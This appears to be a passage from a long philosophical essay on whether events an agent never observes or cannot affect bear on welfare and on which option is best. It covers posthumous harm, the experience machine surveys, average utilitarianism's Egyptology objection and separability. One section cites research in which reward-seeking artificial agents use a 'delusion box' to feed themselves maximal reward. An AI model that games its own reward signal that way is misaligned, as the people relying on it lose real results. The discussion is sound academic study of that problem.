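The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a similar example from Shelly Kagan, which compares two lives of a businessman that feel exactly the same to him. In one, his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, they are all pretending for their own gain. Most people feel the first life is better. Defenders of the experience requirement can reply that this feeling isn't about the businessman's welfare. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply this way to a similar comparison, suggesting that people prefer the life that contributes more to the world. Disapproval of the deceivers may also influence people's judgment. These explanations are plausible, but they don't obviously explain why someone thinking only of himself would still prefer real love to the pretence.

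Hawkins distinguishes the experience requirement from experientialism, the view that only mental states are good or bad for a person in themselves. Someone can reject experientialism and keep the requirement by holding that states of affairs can be good or bad for a person, but only if she knows about them. Hawkins calls this the conditional value thesis and doesn't defend it.

She separates some of the alternatives by comparing four lives in which a woman named Polly wants something. The lives differ only in whether Polly gets it and whether she ever knows the outcome. The last row of the table applies the same test to the conditional value thesis, assuming that it is good for Polly to get what she wants and bad for her not to.

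| What matters for Polly's welfare | How the four lives rank |
|---|---|
| Whether she gets what she wants | Both lives in which she gets it are better than both lives in which she doesn't |
| Whether she knows how things turned out | Both lives in which she knows are better than both lives in which she doesn't |
| Whether she gets it, but only if she knows | Best if she knows she got it, worst if she knows she didn't, and in between if she never knows |

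On L. W. Sumner's theory of welfare, a person must be happy to be well off, but her happiness counts for less if it rests on false information. Hawkins points out that this means a person can be worse off than she thinks, but never better off.

### Harm after death

People cannot observe what happens after they die. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg imagines a woman who devotes thirty years to building up an institution. It collapses shortly before she dies, but her friends hide the news and she dies content. Feinberg argues that if the collapse harms her, it should also harm her if it comes shortly after her death, because in both cases her life's work fails and she never learns of it.

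The traditional objection, which goes back to Epicurus, is that after death there is nobody left to harm. The collapse also seems unable to harm the woman while she is alive, unless causes can work backwards in time. *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (Pitcher, 1984) answers that the victim is the living woman, and that the later event harms her by making something true of her, without causing any change in her. Feinberg adopts this answer. In Pitcher's analogy, if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, this would make it true that Reagan, while in office, was the second-to-last president. Similarly, the collapse makes it true that the woman spent thirty years on a project that would fail.

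The analogy shows how a later event can bear on an earlier person without backward causation. It doesn't show that the event is bad for her, since being the second-to-last president is not in itself a misfortune. To show that, Feinberg and Pitcher need a theory on which the failure of a person's aims is bad for her even if she never feels it.

If they are right, an event can harm a person without any signal passing between the two. Suppose the woman who sends the colony ship cares about the colony more than anything else. Its failure 12 billion light years away would make her life worse, even though no trace of it could ever reach Earth.

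### Desires about distant things

Desire theories of welfare provide the support that Feinberg and Pitcher's view needs. On these theories, a person's life goes better when the world turns out the way she wants, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that, on such a theory, whether it is better to light a candle in an ancient Roman general's tomb can depend on whether he wanted people to light candles there long after his death.

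Derek Parfit gives the standard objection to unrestricted desire theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines meeting a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

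The difficulty arises for any desire, however remote its object. On this theory, someone who wants there to be happy people in a galaxy beyond the horizon is better off if there are. She could even improve her life by developing a strong desire for something remote that is almost certainly true, such as the galaxy having more than a thousand stars.

Parfit proposes counting only desires about one's own life, so the stranger's cure does not benefit him. But he accepts that events he never hears of can still matter if they bear on what he was trying to do with his life. He imagines being in exile, unable to learn what has become of his children. He had wanted above all to be a good parent, and their lives go badly, partly because of how he raised them. Parfit thinks his own life has gone worse as a result. The drawback of the restriction is that it needs a boundary between desires about one's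 life and other desires. A doctor's desire to help end a disease is about her life, but her desire for the disease to end is not, though she may care much more about the second.

Mark Overvold proposed a more exact boundary in 1980. Roughly, a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be true at a time when she didn't exist. This excludes desires about the stranger and about anything that happens after her death. But it also excludes a mother's desire for her child to recover from an illness, even if she is at the bedside when it happens, because the child could have recovered even if she were no longer alive.

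Another proposal is that the person must still have the desire when it is satisfied. This works for Parfit's example only because the person has forgotten the stranger. If he remembered the stranger, the proposal would imply that the cure benefits him.

A desire theorist could instead require awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which the benefit comes from believing that you are getting what you want. A cure that Parfit never hears about then does nothing for him, but Nagel's betrayed man is doing very well, because he believes that he has loyal friends. Requiring knowledge instead, as the conditional value thesis does, gives a better result. The man doesn't have loyal friends, so he can't benefit from knowing that he does. Even on this view, though, the betrayal is not in itself bad for him.

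Finally, a desire theorist can accept that the cure benefits Parfit but say the benefit is small. This is consistent and avoids drawing a boundary, but it means accepting a conclusion Parfit found implausible.

Parfit's restriction seems the best of these, since it excludes the stranger without denying that the betrayed man is worse off. The choice between them matters for the general's candle, because nobody will experience the general's wish coming true. It makes no difference to the colony ship, because the colonists would experience their own happiness. It also doesn't affect whether Parfit should help the stranger if he gets the chance, because the cure is very good for the stranger even if it may do nothing for Parfit.

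### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that more than experience matters. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and once inside they would not remember plugging in. If only experience matters for a person's welfare, life in the machine is the best one available. Nozick expected most people to refuse it. Many philosophers took the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain.

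The objection assumes that people would refuse because they thought life in the machine would be worse for them. Hawkins doubts that this is the only reason. She says she would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. Others may doubt that the machine would work, or worry about who would look after their children. People may also prefer their current life simply because they are used to it, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

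Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education tells it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, apologises, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions of the story to groups of 24 students. When real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it would be the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% still chose to stay. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13% of De Brigard's respondents chose reality, but that figure fits only the prison version.)

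De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave whatever life they are used to, real or not. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) restates the case and adds risk aversion as another possible influence. The result is good evidence that people will accept an unreal life, but weaker evidence about whether experience is all that matters, for two reasons. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed story doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Hawkins adds that the machine in the story offers only the ordinary mixture of good and bad that the student has lived through so far, not bliss.

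In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to design a fairer question than Nozick's. He first gave 79 people Nozick's original story, and 16% said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He then asked 82 people what would be best for a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of these, 54.5% chose the machine.

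Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the increase, judging by Weijers's own breakdown. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) divides a difference of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias might account for as many as 24 points, with the other 16 due to the way Nozick told his story.

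Basil Smith offered a rival explanation in 2011, which was that people who leave their current life would lose particular friends, relatives and places, and it is rational to want to keep those. Weijers followed this up with two new surveys. In the first, the machine offered far more enjoyment than real life, no health problems, and simulated, enhanced versions of the person's favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said they should accept. The second survey added that all the person's family and friends had already entered their own machines, where nobody could contact them. Of 101 respondents, 68% said they should accept.

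Weijers takes the increase to show that relationships matter more to people than reality does. That may be true, but a hedonist would also predict the increase, because a real life without one's family and friends is less pleasant. The first survey is harder for a hedonist to explain, because 58% refused the machine even though it offered more pleasure and better company.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of participants would accept Nozick's machine in a short version of the story, while 53% would accept a pill that provided the pleasure. But the pill changes only how people feel, so they can accept it without giving up contact with the world.

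Rowland changed Weijers's story about Boris so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 respondents, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| What respondents had to choose between | Number of respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine or their own life (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
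| For Boris, a much more enjoyable machine or reality (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| For Boris, an equally enjoyable machine or reality (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Already in a machine, with prison outside (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine, with wealth outside (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| A more enjoyable machine or their own life (Weijers, 2019) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in other machines (Weijers, 2019) | 101 | 68% |

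The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Rowland's study because it didn't let respondents answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems too harsh, since Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If many others had thought so, about half of them should have chosen the machine.

A better objection is what philosophers call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters will still choose reality if they lose no pleasure by doing so, because there is a 1% chance that reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but possibly very little. The surveys together suggest that most people value reality for their own sake and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. Even if everyone surveyed agreed, they could be wrong about what is good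 for them.

Some of the answers that make these surveys poor tests of hedonism bear more directly on whether an agent's unobserved effects count. One of Weijers's respondents refused the machine because of "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." These answers did not address the researchers' question, which was only what would be good for the person plugging in. But once inside the machine, the philosopher would never have found out how the husband and son were doing. The respondents evidently thought that the effects of their choice on other people mattered even if they would never learn of those effects.

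### Percepts and states of the world

Theorists of artificial agents have had to decide explicitly whether an agent's goals should concern what it will observe or what will happen. In their models, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a percept, which contains all the information that reaches it from outside at that step. Write h for the history of actions and percepts so far. If the agent's goals concern its percepts, the value of an action a is

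$$V(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid h,a)\,u(o)$$

where o is a possible sequence of future percepts and u(o) is how desirable that sequence is. If its goals concern the world, the value is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid h,a)\,U(s)$$

where s is a possible course of events in the agent's model of the world, including events it will never perceive.

Suppose pressing one button launches the colony ship and pressing another does nothing, and the agent expects the same percepts either way. The probabilities in the first formula are the same for both buttons, so the agent must be indifferent between them whatever u is. The probabilities in the second formula differ, because launching the ship makes a future with colonists more likely. An agent that uses this formula can prefer to launch the ship.

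A designer could also make the agent value the act of pressing the launch button. But then it would press the button just as eagerly if it knew the ship had no engine.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) how goals about percepts can go wrong. They gave their agents a "delusion box" that let them rewrite their own inputs. An agent that seeks reward signals will use the box to send itself the highest possible reward, much as a hedonist would enter Nozick's machine. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent had no reason to use the box, since it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

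Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and then calculates utility from the model. It no longer gains by rewriting its inputs, because its model will show that the world outside the box is unchanged. The agent still has only its percepts as evidence, but it uses them to infer what is happening and assigns utility to that.

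Hibbard acknowledges that this won't work in every environment, because the designer has to specify what the agent should look for in a model before the agent has learned it. The model may also be wrong about the colony, in which case no later observation will correct it, and the agent is in the same position as the woman who estimated the ship's chances at 10%.

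## Can an event that no option changes alter which option is best?

The isolation argument's first premise is that an agent's reasons to choose one option over another come from differences between the options. A causally isolated event is not one of those differences, but it might still affect how much those differences are worth. A football team winning 2–0 with five minutes left should defend, and a team losing 1–0 should attack. Neither team can change the earlier goals, but a captain who ignored the score would make bad decisions.

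The score matters because leagues award points for winning matches, so the value of another goal depends on the goals before it. If a league ranked teams only by goal difference over the whole season, the captain could ignore the score and play for the best expected goal difference in the last five minutes. Similarly, whether an agent can ignore isolated events depends on how the parts of a world determine its value. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and axiologies differ on how the parts determine the value of the whole.

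### When the background cancels out

In any decision, the foreground is the part of the world that differs between the options, and the background is the part that is the same whichever option the agent takes. The background includes every causally isolated event, the whole past and most of what is happening on Earth now. If the value of a world is the value of its foreground plus the value of its background, the background cancels out of every comparison, as b does in (10 + b) − (7 + b) = 3, so it can't change which option is best or by how much.

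Saving a village helps the villagers just as much in a universe with a trillion inhabited planets as in a universe with one. The gain is a smaller percentage of the larger universe's total value, but subtracting the total value if the village is not saved from the total if it is leaves only the villagers' gain.

### Why averages don't cancel

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone in them. Suppose nine people each have welfare 4, and someone can add a tenth person at welfare 5. The average rises to 4.1. If the nine people each have welfare 6 instead, adding the same person lowers the average to 5.9. The tenth life is identical in both cases and doesn't affect the other nine people, but average utilitarianism says that adding it improves the outcome in the first case and worsens it in the second.

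In general, adding a person at welfare w to n people whose average welfare is ā changes the average by

$$\frac{w-\bar{a}}{n+1}$$

The average welfare of the background determines whether the addition is good or bad, and the size of the background affects how good or bad it is.

An averagist can still ignore the background in many decisions. If two options lead to the same number of people, the one with the higher total also has the higher average, whoever else exists. Curing a neighbour is therefore an improvement regardless of what happened in ancient Egypt. The background matters when a decision affects how many people there will be, such as whether to have a child or launch a colony ship. If the ship affects only the colonists, an averagist should launch it only if they will be happier than the average inhabitant of the universe, and most of those inhabitants may live where nobody on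 Earth can ever observe them.

### The Egyptology objection

Average utilitarianism came to include past people through an attempt to fix another problem. If the average covers only people alive after the choice, killing anyone whose welfare is below the average raises it. In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), McMahan credits Parfit with suggesting that the average should cover everyone who ever lives. Killing someone with good years ahead then reduces total welfare but not the number of people counted, so the average falls.

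McMahan objects that, on this version, whether to have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Parfit (1984) makes the same objection in *Reasons and Persons* with a famous example. If the ancient Egyptians had a very high quality of life, a child born today is more likely to lower the all-time average, so having the child is more likely to be bad. But, he writes, "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

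McMahan also constructs a case in which learning about the past changes which option is better. A society can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50. It has reliable information about 10,000 existing people, all at welfare 1. Average welfare, including these people, would be 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller, so the smaller group is better. If the society then discovers that a million people lived in the recent past, also at welfare 1, the averages become 1.36 and 1.05, and the larger group is better. McMahan uses the case to criticise versions of averagism that count only people we know about. The case also shows that the number of past people can matter by itself, since the past and existing people all have the same welfare.

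The Egyptology objection is about whether past lives matter directly, not whether they provide evidence. Suppose the parents already know that their child will have welfare 5 and will not affect anyone else, so they could learn nothing about the child's prospects by studying Egypt. Under averagism, whether they should have the child still depends on how well the Egyptians lived. It also depends on how well anyone in a galaxy beyond the horizon lives, which no research will ever reveal.

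Restricting the average to present and future people excludes the ancient Egyptians but has other strange results. Parfit imagines a future in which all nations flourish and the French do best. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and there is only enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been. The theory still counts this future as better, because the average rises when billions of people whose lives would have been good, but less good than those of the French, never exist.

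Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023) groups lives by when they start, calculates an average for each group, and adds the averages together, so the Egyptians no longer matter to a birth today. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) that this avoids only the most literal version of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians, who lived across an ocean that neither people could cross. People today would have to consider aliens in galaxies too distant to contact in a lifetime. Special relativity adds another difficulty. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which far-apart events happen at the same time, so whether a particular alien belongs to a child's generation could depend on how fast the person asking is moving.

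Adding up the average welfare of each period can even favour a change that harms everyone. Tarsney and colleagues describe three people with welfare 11, 21 and 31. The people at 21 and 31 are born in the first period and the person at 11 in the second, so the averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit of welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

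The averagist also can't group people by their morally significant relationships instead of their birth dates, because those relationships don't divide people into separate groups. Tarsney and colleagues point out that a chain of such relationships may connect someone today to an ancient Egyptian, even though the two have no direct one.

### Separability and additive axiologies

Wilkinson states the principle behind the Egyptology objection in general form and calls it Separability for Outcomes. An outcome is a complete history of the world. For any outcomes A, B and C,

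$$A \succeq B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad A\oplus C \succeq B\oplus C$$

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and A⊕C is an outcome containing everything morally significant in both A and C. If C is what happened in ancient Egypt, adding it to both A and B leaves their ranking unchanged.

Some histories can't literally be combined. Nelson cannot both die at Trafalgar and survive it. Wilkinson deals with this by ignoring morally insignificant details, such as the exact time and place of an event. The combined outcome might contain a Nelson who survives and a different but morally equivalent person who dies. (Wilkinson discusses a stronger principle for risky options, which raises separate problems.)

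Separability for Outcomes excludes many axiologies, though it may look like a minor condition. Wilkinson assumes, among other things, that the value of an outcome depends only on how welfare is distributed among people.

- If two outcomes each contain only one person, the same in both, the better outcome is the one in which that person is better off.
- If two outcomes have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good. This is called Anonymity.
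- There are few enough restrictions on which outcomes are possible.

Given these assumptions, separability implies that the axiology is additive, meaning that the value of A⊕C is the value of A plus the value of C. Wilkinson attributes this result to Teruji Thomas's chapter *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022). He cites similar theorems in a 2005 book by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson and in a 2014 paper by Marcus Pivato. Tarsney and colleagues list slightly different assumptions, including completeness (the theory can compare any two outcomes) and continuity (roughly, there are no sudden jumps in value).

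To see why the result holds, suppose that, on some theory, one life at welfare 5 is exactly as good as five lives at welfare 1. Under separability, replacing the one life with the five leaves the value of any world unchanged, because everyone else is the same in both cases. A life at 5 is therefore always worth five lives at 1. (If no whole number matches exactly, groups of lives can be compared instead.) Lives at other levels also have fixed values, and the value of a population is the sum of its members' values. Anonymity ensures that lives at the same level have the same value, and the assumption about one-person worlds ensures that a life's value rises with its welfare.

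Completeness and continuity ensure that the value of a life at each welfare level can be expressed as an ordinary number. A theory that ranks outcomes first by the number of lives at welfare 5, and uses the other lives only to break ties, satisfies separability. But on this theory no number of lives at welfare 1 equals one life at 5, so it can't express the value of a population as a single sum. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, acknowledge that an axiology can be separable without being additive, though none of the theories they discuss is an example.

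Additive axiologies differ in how they count each person's welfare. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism first subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, by applying a function that rises less and less steeply as welfare increases. The table shows how each evaluates adding a person at welfare 5, with c = 2 and the square root as the prioritarian function.

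| Axiology | Added to nine people at 4 | Added to nine people at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Better by 0.1 | Worse by 0.1 |
| Total utilitarianism | Better by 5 | Better by 5 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Better by 3 | Better by 3 |
| Prioritarianism | Better by 2.24 | Better by 2.24 |

The additive theories assign different values to the new life, but each gives the same answer in both columns. The isolation argument therefore works for additive theories, but an average utilitarian has no reason to accept it.

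The argument may need less than full separability. Since it concerns isolated events, it could rely on a restricted principle that applies only when C is out of reach. That principle would leave open whether neighbours can affect each other's worth. Tarsney and colleagues agree that someone can find the Egyptology objection convincing without accepting separability for every pair of people.

But if Anonymity is true, the restricted principle implies the full one. By Anonymity, the world would be just as good if any group of people, including the people next door, were replaced by people with the same levels of welfare in an isolated galaxy. Under the restricted principle, the people in that galaxy can't affect how the options rank, so the people next door can't either. Anyone who accepts only the restricted principle must therefore hold that where people are, or how they are related, matters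 in itself.

### Inequality with people out of reach

An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad wherever it occurs has to reject even the restricted principle. On a crude version of this view, the value of an outcome is its total welfare minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off people. An agent can give two people welfare 5 each, or give one of them 4 and the other 7. If nobody else exists, the equal division is better, by 10 to 8. But if two people in an isolated galaxy have welfare 2 and 9, the gap is 7 under either option, so the unequal division is better, by 15 to 14.

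Parfit describes a case that seems to support this kind of egalitarianism. Rich and Poor live in societies that can communicate only through one traveller, who can either prevent a decline in Rich's quality of life or raise Poor to the level that Rich would fall to. Parfit expects most people to say that helping Poor is better, partly because neither man would then be worse off than the other. But he stipulates that Poor would gain more than Rich would lose, so a total utilitarian would help Poor too. The traveller can affect both men, so neither is part of the background.

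In another case, Parfit compares two possible worlds from before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In the first, the Americas are uninhabited. In the second, the people there have worthwhile lives but are worse off than the people across the ocean, and neither group knows about the other. Parfit calls the inequality a bad feature of the second world but denies that it makes that world worse than the first. He says it would not have been better if the worse-off people had never existed.

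Relational egalitarians object only to inequality between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. This view isn't separable either. Tarsney and colleagues say it might imply that someone shouldn't create a person whose life would be slightly good but much worse than the lives of others in the community. They find this less absurd than consulting Egyptologists, because the person would have relationships with those others. McMahan similarly allows that equality might make it relevant to compare a child with contemporaries, but he thinks inequality between people now and people in the remote past hardly matters.

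Relational egalitarians reject Anonymity, because they think the same levels of welfare can be better or worse depending on who is connected to whom. This lets them accept the restricted principle and, with it, the isolation argument, since people in causally isolated galaxies can't trade with anyone here or live under the same government.

### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His best-known example is a person's appreciation of something beautiful. Moore thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness alone has little value, but that the two together can be very valuable. He also suggested that punishing a wicked person might improve things overall, even though it adds pain to an already bad situation.

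If Moore was right about punishment, an event that nobody can change may determine whether causing pain makes the world better or worse. A judge who cares only about giving people what they deserve has to find out whether the defendant committed the crime. The judge can't change what the defendant did, but few people would find it absurd for it to affect the sentence.

In these examples, though, the parts of the whole are causally connected. The viewer sees the beautiful object, and the court punishes the person who committed the crime. An isolated event has no such connection to anything the agent does. Organic unities undermine the isolation argument only if some have parts that are causally isolated from each other. Rarity is a good candidate for such a unity, because whether something is rare depends on how many others there are, wherever they are.

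### The last frog and the second symphony

Suppose a conservationist can save only one of two frog species in her valley. One of them also lives on an island that she can't reach. She should probably save the species that lives only in the valley. Nothing she does will change the island frogs, but they affect which option is best. Similarly, a copy of a symphony's score seems more worth saving if it is the only one.

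Some of the reasons for this are practical. The island frogs may one day recolonise the valley, and an orchestra can play from the other copy of the score. These reasons disappear if the only other frogs and the only other copy of the score are beyond the cosmological horizon, where no one on Earth will ever see or use them. If rarity is valuable in itself, the frogs in the valley are still worth less because of their distant relatives. This seems much harder to believe than the same claim about the island frogs, so the practical reasons probably explain much of the original intuition.

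In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that variety is valuable for its own sake. He says that Michelangelo's original *David* has more value than any of its replicas, and that being the first to reach the South Pole is a greater achievement than being the thousandth. He thinks something similar may be true of lives. He judges a world he calls Variety to be better than one he calls Homogeneity. Both have the same vast number of people. In Variety, they lead excellent and very different lives, while in Homogeneity, they are all identical copies of the best-off person in Variety.

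Two assumptions that most axiologies share imply instead that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare level of the best-off person, while leaving their lives as different as before, makes some people better off and nobody worse off, so it is an improvement. The resulting world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is also better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by denying that welfare levels are all that matter when comparing worlds.

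On the saturation view, each additional similar experience adds less value, and the combined value of such experiences approaches a limit. Suppose that n very similar experiences are worth 100n/(n + 10) in total. The first is worth about 9.1, but if 90 of them already exist in isolated galaxies, another one here adds only about 0.1. An agent choosing between creating this experience and a novel one worth 1 should create the novel one, but she should create the similar one if the galaxies were empty.

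Forethought's draft accepts that the view violates separability, but says it does so in a more limited and milder way than other non-separable theories. An experience affects the worth only of experiences that resemble it, and further copies lose little worth until there are a great many. In a follow-up reply to readers, MacAskill says that a second identical life would be worth almost as much as the first. The lives of ancient Egyptians would therefore make little difference to the worth of a birth today.

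A large enough universe might still make a big difference. One reader objects that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already have contributed all the value it can, so nothing anyone does here could add value. A finite universe with enough similar experiences would have nearly the same effect.

Another objection, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off without benefiting anyone. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must sometimes accept this too. He also compares the world to a single life. Given a very long life, most people would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if they would never get bored. MacAskill suggests that impartial ethics may treat all beings as parts of one collective person. What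 happens to others could then affect the value of one person's experiences, just as earlier parts of a life can affect the value of later ones.

The comparison seems weakest for isolated lives. A person who chooses variety experiences all of it, but nobody will live both a life on Earth and a life in the far galaxy. Unless one already believes that all beings form one collective person, there is little reason to think that a life there makes a similar life here less valuable.

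### Events that affect welfare directly

An isolated event can still be relevant under an additive axiology. One of MacAskill's readers distinguishes the claim that a person's welfare depends on what happens elsewhere from the claim that a person with a fixed level of welfare counts for more or less depending on what happens elsewhere. Separability excludes only the second claim.

Suppose that a composer wants above all to write the greatest symphony in the universe, and that fulfilling this desire would benefit her even if she never knew she had succeeded. Whether she benefits from finishing her symphony then depends on whether someone in an isolated galaxy has written a better one. A total utilitarian who accepts this theory of welfare can't ignore the distant composer, even though he can still add up everyone's welfare. To use the isolation argument, he also has to assume that isolated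 events don't change how much each option benefits the people it affects.

### What each side must accept

Someone who accepts separability and the auxiliary assumptions must choose among additive axiologies, each of which has an unwelcome consequence. Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

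A positive critical level avoids this but has a consequence that may be worse. If the level is 1, adding ten people in torment, each at welfare −100, changes the value of the world by 10 × (−101) = −1,010. Adding 2,021 people whose lives are worth living, each at welfare 0.5, changes it by 2,021 × (−0.5) = −1,010.5. On this view, then, it is better to add the people in torment. Prioritarianism also needs a critical level, at zero or above, and faces the same dilemma.

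Defenders of separability must also say that the exact duplicates in Homogeneity are worth no less for being duplicates, and that inequality between strangers is not bad in itself. Both claims are easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, but people who value variety or equality for its own sake will disagree.

Average utilitarianism rejects separability, but it also has troubling results. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people at welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so average utilitarianism implies that adding the person whose life is bad is better. In a case that Parfit calls Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and sadistic tyrants will make any children these people have suffer slightly less than their parents. Having the children would raise the average, so the theory implies that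 these people ought to have children.

An averagist must also estimate how well off people are throughout the universe, including in places she will never get information from, to make decisions about births and colony ships. Someone who values equality everywhere or the rarity of certain lives needs similar estimates. An averagist who finds this absurd but thinks the additive axiologies seem no better could average over only the people she can affect.

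## Should an agent assess only the part of the world it can affect?

The causal domain restriction is the rule that an agent should apply its axiology, or theory of value, only to the part of the world it can causally affect, presumably its future light cone. An average utilitarian who follows the rule leaves ancient Egypt and distant galaxies out of the average, so they don't affect her decisions. Nick Bostrom discussed the rule in connection with infinite worlds, but an agent can also use it in a finite one.

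Suppose ten people in an agent's future light cone have welfare 2, and ninety people outside it have welfare 8. The agent can create another ten people at welfare 4. This would raise the average inside the light cone from 2 to 3, so an averagist who counts only the people inside it should create them. But it would lower the average for the whole world from 7.4 to about 7.1, so an averagist who counts everyone should not.

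It is attractive to say that an agent should assess only the part of the world she can affect. This explains why she doesn't need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were to decide whether to have children, and she doesn't have to guess how well off people are in galaxies she can't reach. The rule makes a difference only in non-additive axiologies such as averagism, because in additive ones the people she can't affect add the same value to every option.

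### Consequences or the whole world

Philosophers have long asked whether to judge an act by its consequences or by the whole world that results. G. E. Moore called an act right if no alternative had better consequences. Bertrand Russell called such an act "most fortunate" and said that the right act was the one probably most fortunate on the agent's evidence.

Broad (1914), in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, objects that both philosophers divide the universe twice. They separate everything before the decision from everything after it, and then separate the decision's consequences from the rest of the future. Broad takes the consequences to be whatever would have been different if the agent had not acted.

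Broad uses Moore's own principle of organic unities to argue against these cuts. The act with the best consequences may make the universe worse, because those consequences may combine badly with the past or with the unaffected part of the future. Under averagism, the ten new people in the example above improve the part of the world that the agent can affect but make the whole world worse.

Broad also imagines an omniscient God. Most people would say that everything God does is right and produces the greatest possible good, and that the two are necessarily connected. But on Moore's definition, God might have to choose between doing what is right and making the universe as good as possible. Broad concludes that assessing only part of the universe is arbitrary. He defines a right act as one that makes the total value of the universe at least as great as any alternative would.

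This definition includes the agent's motives, which are not consequences of the act because they come before it. Broad thinks the universe may be better if someone acts from a sense of duty, with bad results, than if he acts from a desire to cause pain, with much better results. If motives do have this kind of value, the causal domain restriction could mislead even a total utilitarian who counted that value, because the restriction would leave out something that differs between the options. Including the act and its motive in the domain would easily fix this. The problem with the background is harder to fix, since the purpose of the rule is to leave the background out.

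Carlson (1995), in *Consequentialism Reconsidered*, also holds that an agent should assess the whole world, arguing that consequentialism should be "temporally neutral rather than future oriented". In the chapter *Consequentialism Characterized*, Carlson concedes that "consequentialism" may then be a misleading name, since the theory no longer deals with consequences in the ordinary sense. The chapter also explains how an egoist could accept that value determines which acts are right, by counting only what concerns the agent herself as part of an act's relevant outcome. The causal domain restriction has the same form, with "what the agent can affect" in place of "what concerns the agent". This similarity to egoism may be unwelcome to an averagist who wants an impartial theory.

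Tarsney and Thomas develop Broad's point into an objection to the restriction. They think much of the appeal of consequentialism comes from the idea that everyone has reason to make the world better from an impartial point of view. It is much harder to explain why an agent should make her own future light cone better if doing so makes the world worse.

She might reply that she is responsible only for what she can affect. This would explain why she ignores the ninety people outside her light cone, but not why the ten people already inside it should set the standard for new lives, since her decision doesn't affect them either. The reply would be more convincing if the rule excluded everyone her decision doesn't affect, but that version has its own problems.

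### Two agents with the same values

The restriction can also bring agents into conflict even if they accept the same theory and know all the same facts. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, A and B are both averagists who count only people in their own future light cones. A chooses first, at time 1, between two options:

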